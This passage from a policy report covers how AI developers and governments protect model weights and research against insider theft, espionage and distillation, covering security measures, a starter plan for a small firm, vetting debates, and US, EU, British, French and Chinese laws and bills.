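The 1 percent figure is invented, and real risks are not fully independent. A spy agency may recruit two friends, or a busy colleague may approve requests without reading them. But the table shows that the company gains a lot from either cutting the number of people or requiring a second approval, and even more from doing both.

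Separating projects limits what a single insider can learn. A company classifies its documents, gives each team access only to what its work requires, and enforces those limits in software. This is one of the few measures that would have limited a theft like Ding's. It also keeps researchers from learning about each other's results.

Limits on outgoing traffic slow the theft of large files. They offer almost no protection against the theft of a document, and they don't stop a competitor from distilling the model through ordinary customer accounts.

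Encryption during use, or confidential computing, protects weights while a model runs. When the protected part of the chip starts up, it measures the program loaded there and signs the result with a key built into the hardware, producing a report called an attestation. The owner's key server compares the attestation with the approved program and releases the decryption key only if they match. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected area, where even data centre administrators cannot read them. The approved program must also restrict what it sends out, because encryption does not help if the program lets a user export the weights.

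Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations of this technology and systems in daily use. Different chips have no common attestation standard, and most current work covers running a model, not training it, although training involves equally sensitive data and methods.

Travel rules cover devices that leave the office. In another DGSI case, employees visiting an important foreign market had to install a local app on their work phones because their contacts there used no other. The DGSI recommends giving apps only the access they need, but this one would not run without access to everything on the phone. A travel phone without company files or email would have solved the problem.

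An approved chatbot gives staff a permitted alternative to public ones. A ban on public chatbots is hard to enforce by itself because employees can use their own phones. Reports of suspicious contacts can reveal a pattern that no single employee would see, such as the same stranger offering paid consulting to three engineers.

| Measure | Threat it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
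| Multifactor login and prompt updates | Stolen passwords, known software flaws | An update would have closed the flaw used against LastPass; stolen session tokens get around multifactor login |
| Two-person access | A single insider or deceived employee | Calculation, if the two people act independently |
| Separation of projects | Theft of methods by insiders | Reasoning from cases such as Ding's |
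| Limits on outgoing traffic | Copying of weights | Calculated transfer times; little effect on documents |
| Encryption during use | Intruders and data-centre staff who could read weights in memory | Working hardware, but few large systems in daily use |
| Vetting | Recruited insiders, false identities | Mixed, since it can miss people who turn later |
| Reporting suspicious contacts | Recruitment by spies | DCSA identified about 2,900 incidents in a year; thefts prevented unknown |
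| Travel phones without company data | Intrusive apps, seized or stolen devices | Reasoning from the DGSI case |
| Approved in-house chatbot | Confidential documents in public tools | One DGSI case, with no follow-up on what staff did |
| Signed datasets | Changes to data after publication | Reliable for swapped files; useless if the poison was there before signing |
| Calling back on a known number | Cloned voices | A check through normal channels exposed the fake director in the DGSI case |

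Very few of these protections have had their effectiveness measured in a working company. This is partly unavoidable, because a company can't count the spies it deterred. It could still run drills, such as asking an outside team to copy a dummy file the size of its model weights and timing how long the security staff take to notice.

### What AI companies say they do

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage risks from more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most such measures were voluntary.

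Gekker and colleagues report that three leading developers support confidential computing, though in different ways. OpenAI has called on the industry to extend trusted computing to AI chips. Anthropic co-wrote a technical paper on systems that would run models using confidential computing. Google DeepMind specifies it for its highest-risk models in its Frontier Safety Framework, and only this statement reads like a condition the company sets for itself. None of the three statements establishes that a company already protects its best model this way.

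RAND lists confidential computing among the measures for SL4, so a company that adopts it has met only one of that level's requirements. SL4 is not the same as ASL-4 on Anthropic's scale, which ties a company's precautions to how dangerous a model could be. Gekker and colleagues write that safety policies require stronger controls from ASL-4 upwards, "possibly including" confidential computing, so the measure is optional even there. They expect SL5 to take at least five years of work by companies and governments, which makes any current claim to have reached that level hard to believe.

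Outside checks have produced little public evidence about AI companies' security. Companies do hire assessors such as Irregular, and *AI Security Priorities* lists three Irregular employees among its authors. But the experts consulted for that paper ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, which suggests that the field still lacks an accepted way to audit them. Without one, a company can truthfully say that outsiders have reviewed its security, but readers can't tell how thorough the review was.

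HD Moore's planted secrets provided an outside check on providers' promises, and some failed it. Ding's trial showed that a Google engineer could upload confidential files for almost a year. Neither check covered the protection of a frontier model's weights. Attestation could eventually help here, since it lets a customer verify which program handles a prompt without relying on the provider's word.

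### Five measures for a firm of 200 people

Suppose an AI firm with 200 employees has trained its own model with 70 billion weights and keeps them private on rented servers. Twenty employees can copy the weights. The firm has no security department and can't afford everything in the guidance. It could reasonably start with these five measures:

1. Make a list of all its computers and accounts, require multifactor login and install updates promptly. The NSA treats these steps as the foundation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026), and they help against almost every outside attacker. Physical security keys are better than codes sent by text message, because they do not work on a fake login page.
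2. Cut the number of people who can copy the weights from 20 to five, and require two of them to approve each copy. This costs little apart from some delays.
3. Limit outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights, and send an alert when it rises. At two bytes per weight, the file is only 140 gigabytes and would leave in about 31 hours at 10 megabits per second. The limit therefore helps only if someone reads the alerts every day, including weekends.
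4. Buy a business chatbot whose contract forbids training on prompts and keeps storage short, and write one page on what staff may enter. Employees probably use chatbots already, so this reduces a leak that is happening now.
5. Name one person to whom staff report strange approaches, and require a call back on a known number before anyone sends money, passwords or files. This takes some staff time but no new equipment, and it also works against impostors who don't use AI.

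Confidential computing can wait until the firm has someone who can run it properly. Signed datasets can also wait unless the firm buys much of its data from outside, in which case it should move quarantine and testing up the list. If it builds on downloaded models, it should require weight-only files from the start. A firm that publishes its weights could drop the second and third measures and focus on protecting its methods and customer data.

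### Vetting and foreign-born staff

The five measures don't include background checks beyond the usual ones. The argument for stricter checks is that an insider already has the access an outside attacker has to gain. Gekker and colleagues point out that commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, so they would miss heavy debts or contact with a foreign intelligence service. A government clearance covers both, along with foreign travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may involve a polygraph test. The experts ranked stronger checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place them among the ten most important priorities.

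Gekker and colleagues propose either extending government clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs or using only parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence. The narrower check seems much easier to justify because American clearances are normally open only to citizens, so a company that required one for all research would lose many of its best candidates. The paper also warns that overly strict rules can slow research and drive talent away.

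Little evidence shows that vetting would have stopped known thefts. The paper cites Ding's theft "for the benefit of China", but Judge Chhabria has since thrown out the espionage convictions. Google hired Ding in 2019, and he started copying files in 2022, so even a thorough check at hiring might have found nothing. Repeated checks could have been more effective, particularly if they covered outside business interests.

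Foreign nationality is an even weaker guide. Gekker and colleagues note that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. Employers who relied on suspicion of foreigners would miss someone posing convincingly as an American, but they might catch that person with a careful identity check.

Nationality can still carry some information about risk, because a government may threaten an employee's relatives at home to pressure someone who has no wish to spy. Suppose 40 of the firm's 200 employees come from a country whose intelligence service recruits aggressively. Suppose also, using invented rates, that one in 1,000 of them would pass on secrets, compared with one in 5,000 of their colleagues. Excluding all 40 would remove about 56 percent of the expected risk, but the firm would lose a fifth of its staff, and 999 of every 1,000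 people excluded would be innocent. In the earlier example, cutting access from 20 people to five, regardless of nationality, removed 73 percent of the risk from a single insider.

American and British law generally forbids employers from treating people worse because of their national origin, with some exceptions, including for national security. A company runs less legal risk if it applies the same checks to everyone in a sensitive job and acts on conduct, such as an undeclared second company, a borrowed badge or unexplained uploads.

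Suspecting employees because of their origin can also make a company less secure. The employees a foreign service is most likely to approach are often the ones whose reports would be most useful. If they expect to lose access or their jobs for having relatives abroad, they may think it safer not to report an approach.

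## National laws and policies

The US government can prosecute people who steal model weights and impose sanctions on foreign laboratories, which companies can't do. Since 2024, US presidents have responded to AI espionage mostly by giving orders to federal agencies and offering companies help. The European Union instead legally requires developers of the largest models to secure them.

### What American presidents have ordered

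President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, gave his national security staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) 90 days to recommend changes to the intelligence agencies' priorities, so that the agencies would pay more attention to foreign spying on AI. It gave ODNI and several departments 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could compromise them.

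Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would reveal training techniques or algorithmic improvements. An investor may learn these without stealing them, so ordinary security measures would not help.

The first deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump took office, and the second on 22 April. Biden had not required the agencies to publish either result, so outsiders can't tell whether they finished the work.

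Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, turned to distillation on 23 April 2026 in a memo to department heads, NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns but named no company in the memo, as Defense One (2026) notes. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he committed the government to four things:

- telling American AI companies who was trying to distill their models and how
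- helping the companies coordinate their defences
- developing best practices with them
- exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable

The government has visibly acted on the first and third. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, but did not explain how the government knew. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory, which named six companies and listed warning signs.

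Efforts to hold the accused laboratories accountable have moved more slowly. In April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese developers and sent Beijing a formal message. But in mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still called for Washington to put the accused laboratories on its export blacklist.

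On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, called Biden's memorandum outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Nguyen and Horowitz assess the new memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change.

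On espionage, the main change is that agencies now have orders to work directly with AI companies. Trump gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which a friendly team attacks the company's systems
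- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and cyber security at data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

Help with vetting could be especially useful because commercial background checks have gaps. But the list is optional and joining is voluntary, so a careless company can decline. Trump also dropped Biden's instruction on foreign investment without a similar replacement, though the committee can still examine such deals under its general powers.

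The 120 days ended on 3 October. The agencies do not appear to have published a list of partners or said whether they met the deadline, and the memorandum does not require them to. The September advisory came out before the deadline and contains some threat intelligence, but it is public, so it is weak evidence of closer cooperation. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so some of the results may never become public.

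### A new task force and the end of an old one

On 29 September, Trump ordered the creation of a Super Intelligence Force to secure American leadership in AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the job puts Clayton in charge of broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual for an intelligence chief.

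The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, the task force's six functions include organising criminal and civil cases, preventing overlapping investigations, recommending priorities and writing guidance for prosecutors. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI-related investigation, bring charges or settle a case.

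Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect this to slow investigations. ExecutiveGov reports that the memo rules out delays and lets prosecutors skip the notice in an emergency. In an espionage case, a short delay could be worthwhile if it reveals that two offices are investigating the same suspect. However, the task force also covers fraud and other crimes committed with AI, so it will have to divide its attention between those crimes and theft from AI companies.

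While the department was building this task force, the administration disbanded an older one, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) relays this from a *New York Times* report of 2 December. The Justice Department had coordinated Ding's second indictment through the strike force. The *Times* drew on court records and more than 20 interviews, including with former law enforcement officials, some of whom may be biased in favor of their past work. The newspaper also found that foreign spies were targeting AI companies more often, and named Russia and Persian Gulf states as well as China.

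The new task force only partly replaces the strike force. The strike force joined prosecutors with the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, whereas every task force member ExecutiveGov lists is from the Justice Department. The task force can still contact Commerce, and prosecutors can bring trade-secret cases without either body. The clearest test of the change's effect will be whether prosecutors bring fewer trade-secret cases.

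In July, before these changes, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's attempts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Why existing law fits distillation badly

American law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Model weights on a guarded server clearly meet this definition, as did the documents Ding took. Distilled answers are a harder case, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether they can be trade secrets when someone extracts them systematically. Copyright is not much help either, because American law does not protect text without a human author.

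A provider can sue a distiller for breaking its terms of service, but it must first identify the distiller, who may have used a false name. Breaking the terms is not necessarily a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to search a database had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. A customer who has a legitimate account and trains a model on the provider's outputs is in a somewhat similar position.

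Prosecutors have a much stronger case against someone who uses stolen credentials or keeps opening fake accounts after a ban. According to CNAS, fraudulent access may also count as wire fraud. But most suspects are in China, where American prosecutors can't arrest them. The resellers who act as intermediaries may be easier to reach. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

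Export controls require much less proof. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List if specific facts give it "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. American suppliers then need a licence to send the company controlled goods, and the department can refuse nearly every application. This can cut off the company's supply of chips, but CNAS explains that the department does not currently treat answers from an API as a controlled item. A listed company could therefore still send requests to Claude without breaking the export rules.

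The department listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but the three agencies still named it in September 2026 among the six companies distilling American models. Listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries within weeks. A rule extending the restrictions to firms at least half owned by a listed company would help, but the trade truce with China suspended it until November 2026.

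Sanctions could reach further, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare a national emergency, freeze a foreign company's assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. He could also impose a narrower ban on selling it AI services. Just Security recommends using these powers in stages and giving the laboratories a clear way to get the restrictions lifted, so that they have a reason to stop. China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, which American industry can't easily replace, and sanctions could disrupt American firms that have built products on Chinese models.

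| Legal tool | What the government has to establish | Stolen weights or documents | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | The defendant knowingly took secret information for someone else's benefit | Fits well | Doubtful, because providers sell the answers |
| Economic espionage | The defendant also intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit | Possible, but hard to prove | Even more doubtful |
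| Computer and wire fraud | Unauthorised access, or deception for gain | Fits hackers well | Fits fake accounts, but most suspects are abroad |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to suspect a threat to US interests | Can punish a foreign company that receives them | Does not clearly stop access through an API |
| Emergency sanctions | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Can freeze the recipient's assets | Can ban services, at the risk of retaliation |

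Two other laws make it harder for companies to defend themselves. Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other, and the Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of customers' messages and records. Neither clearly bars a company from warning a rival about a group of fake accounts, but cautious lawyers may want to review each exchange. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement on distillation would take little effort, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division is already on the new task force.

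### Bills in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract American models' abilities, along with the networks that sell them fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers and update its assessment every year for three years. A committee of officials would then have to decide whether each company belongs on the Entity List. The president could also choose to impose sanctions.

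Just Security defends this discretion because a threat the president can withdraw is useful in bargaining. But a president who wants a trade deal can leave the threat unused for years. The assessment would also be slow compared with the campaigns. Alibaba's lasted less than seven weeks, according to Anthropic.

The Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that critics of the US bill against AI model theft think it relies too heavily on terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. They also say the bill lets the government put a company on a public list with too little independent evidence, and that it lacks explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. They want the offence defined as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and they want the government to publish a summary of the evidence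 for each accusation.

Both changes would improve the bill. The September advisory contains dates that don't match the models' releases, and a public summary would let an accused company point out such errors. The narrower definition would exempt a distiller who uses an honestly opened account, but a provider can close that account and sue a customer it can identify.

In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It would have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers. Harrigan argues that China can stay six to twelve months behind the United States while spending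 5 to 10 percent as much. He may be right, but nobody has measured how much distillation saves.

The Remote Access Security Act would address a gap in export controls by letting the Commerce Department regulate access through cloud services and APIs. CNAS considers the act necessary because listing a developer can't by itself fully stop American companies from answering that developer's requests.

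Any of the three bills that does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Congress could attach the model theft bill to the yearly defence bill. By mid-October, the defence bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Democrats will control the new Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Support from both parties improves the chances of a second attempt.

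### Europe and China

Unlike any of the American orders, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

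The law does not define "adequate". To meet a voluntary code of practice, developers must protect their models against insiders and non-state outside attackers, a standard close to RAND's SL3. They must also report serious breaches, including the exfiltration of weights. A company that meets the code could still lose its weights to a capable intelligence service.

Britain and France have concentrated on punishing thieves. Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, taking or disclosing a trade secret for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison. The offence applies even if the defendant did not know he was acting for a foreign power, provided he reasonably ought to have known. US prosecutors have to prove what the defendant actually knew or intended, and the espionage case against Ding failed on that point. The British rule would not necessarily have changed that result, because it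 still requires someone to be acting for a state.

French law could have covered a case like Ding's more easily. The penal code punishes anyone who hands information to a foreign power or a foreign company if using that information could harm the nation's fundamental interests, which include essential parts of France's scientific and economic potential. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison. A prosecutor would have to show that the stolen documents were important enough to affect those interests, but not that the start-up receiving them had links to a government.

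China's laws are broader and vaguer. Since July 2023, its revised Counter-Espionage Law has covered state secrets as well as other documents and data that concern national security and interests. An AI company's unpublished research could plausibly qualify. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Foreign companies can struggle to tell in advance which documents these laws protect.

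China also has reason to worry about espionage. In NSPM-11, Trump told his intelligence chief to make foreign AI technology a priority for intelligence collection. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in September that Chinese companies are legitimate targets in fields such as AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Китайски шпиони използват фалшиви обяви за работа*, citing CNN. During a visit to Shenzhen, Trump said, "We spy on China, they spy on us," as quoted in Outlook India's *The Spies In Your LinkedIn Inbox*.

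Other Chinese laws worry foreign governments more. According to CNAS, the National Intelligence Law and the Cybersecurity Law, both from 2017, require all organisations to cooperate with the security services. A Chinese chatbot provider might therefore have to hand over its users' prompts. After DeepSeek's R1 became popular in early 2025, several governments restricted its chatbot:

| Country | Measure in early 2025 | Whom it affected | Stated reason |
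|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Everyone in the country | Insufficient answers about what data it collected and where it stored them |
| South Korea | DeepSeek stopped new downloads for about two months on the regulator's advice | New users | Breaches of privacy law, including transfers without consent |
| Taiwan | The government banned the service | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Information security and data leaving for China |
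| Australia | The government banned the service | Federal government systems and devices | Extensive data collection and exposure to a foreign government's orders |

The Italian and South Korean decisions apply ordinary privacy law, so DeepSeek could in principle satisfy the regulators by changing its service, as it did in South Korea. It can't remove the reason behind the Australian ban without leaving China. These reasons apply only weakly to a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers. A government that bans the model itself needs another reason, such as a fear of backdoors.

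### Offers of help or binding rules

The American government relies on voluntary cooperation partly because it doesn't know which rules would work. Published evidence supports few of the security measures at AI companies, and a detailed law could force companies to spend money on the wrong ones. Administration officials have also disagreed with each other. The former national cyber director Sean Cairncross clashed with colleagues and industry over how to increase oversight of leading models without burdensome regulation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by the Hindustan Times.

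Governments have a reason to regulate security because a developer suffers only part of the harm when its model is stolen. If a hostile state uses stolen weights to attack hospitals, the developer loses some of its commercial lead, while the hospitals suffer the damage. The developer therefore has too little reason to pay for strong security. This justifies requiring frontier developers to protect their weights against criminals and insiders, since the necessary measures are familiar. It gives less support to making SL5 compulsory, because nobody has yet shown how to reach that level.

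Congress could start by requiring companies to report attempted thefts of model weights. Khanna has written to five AI companies asking for this information, but a law could make reporting mandatory. Reporting would cost far less than rebuilding a data centre, and it would provide the data needed to set a sensible security standard.

Government help also brings a risk of government control. In NSPM-11, Trump offers AI companies protection from spies but also wants contracts to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change a system the military uses without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy. Nguyen, a former NSA employee, links this to a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.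 The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic is also among the companies that would gain most from intelligence about distillation. A company in its position might hesitate to let the NSA examine its data centres or its employees' backgrounds while another part of the government is punishing it. Security help would be easier to accept under a written agreement that keeps it separate from procurement and limits what the agencies may do with the information they collect.

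Open models complicate all of these policies. Once a Chinese developer has distilled an American model and published the resulting weights, other developers can download and build on them, and sanctions on the Chinese developer can't undo this. Tighter rules on sharing could slow the spread, but they would also restrict universities and small companies that have taken nothing from anyone.

Hansen argues that stopping distillation would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. That is only true if American companies use the time to work on safety, and none of the three bills requires them to.
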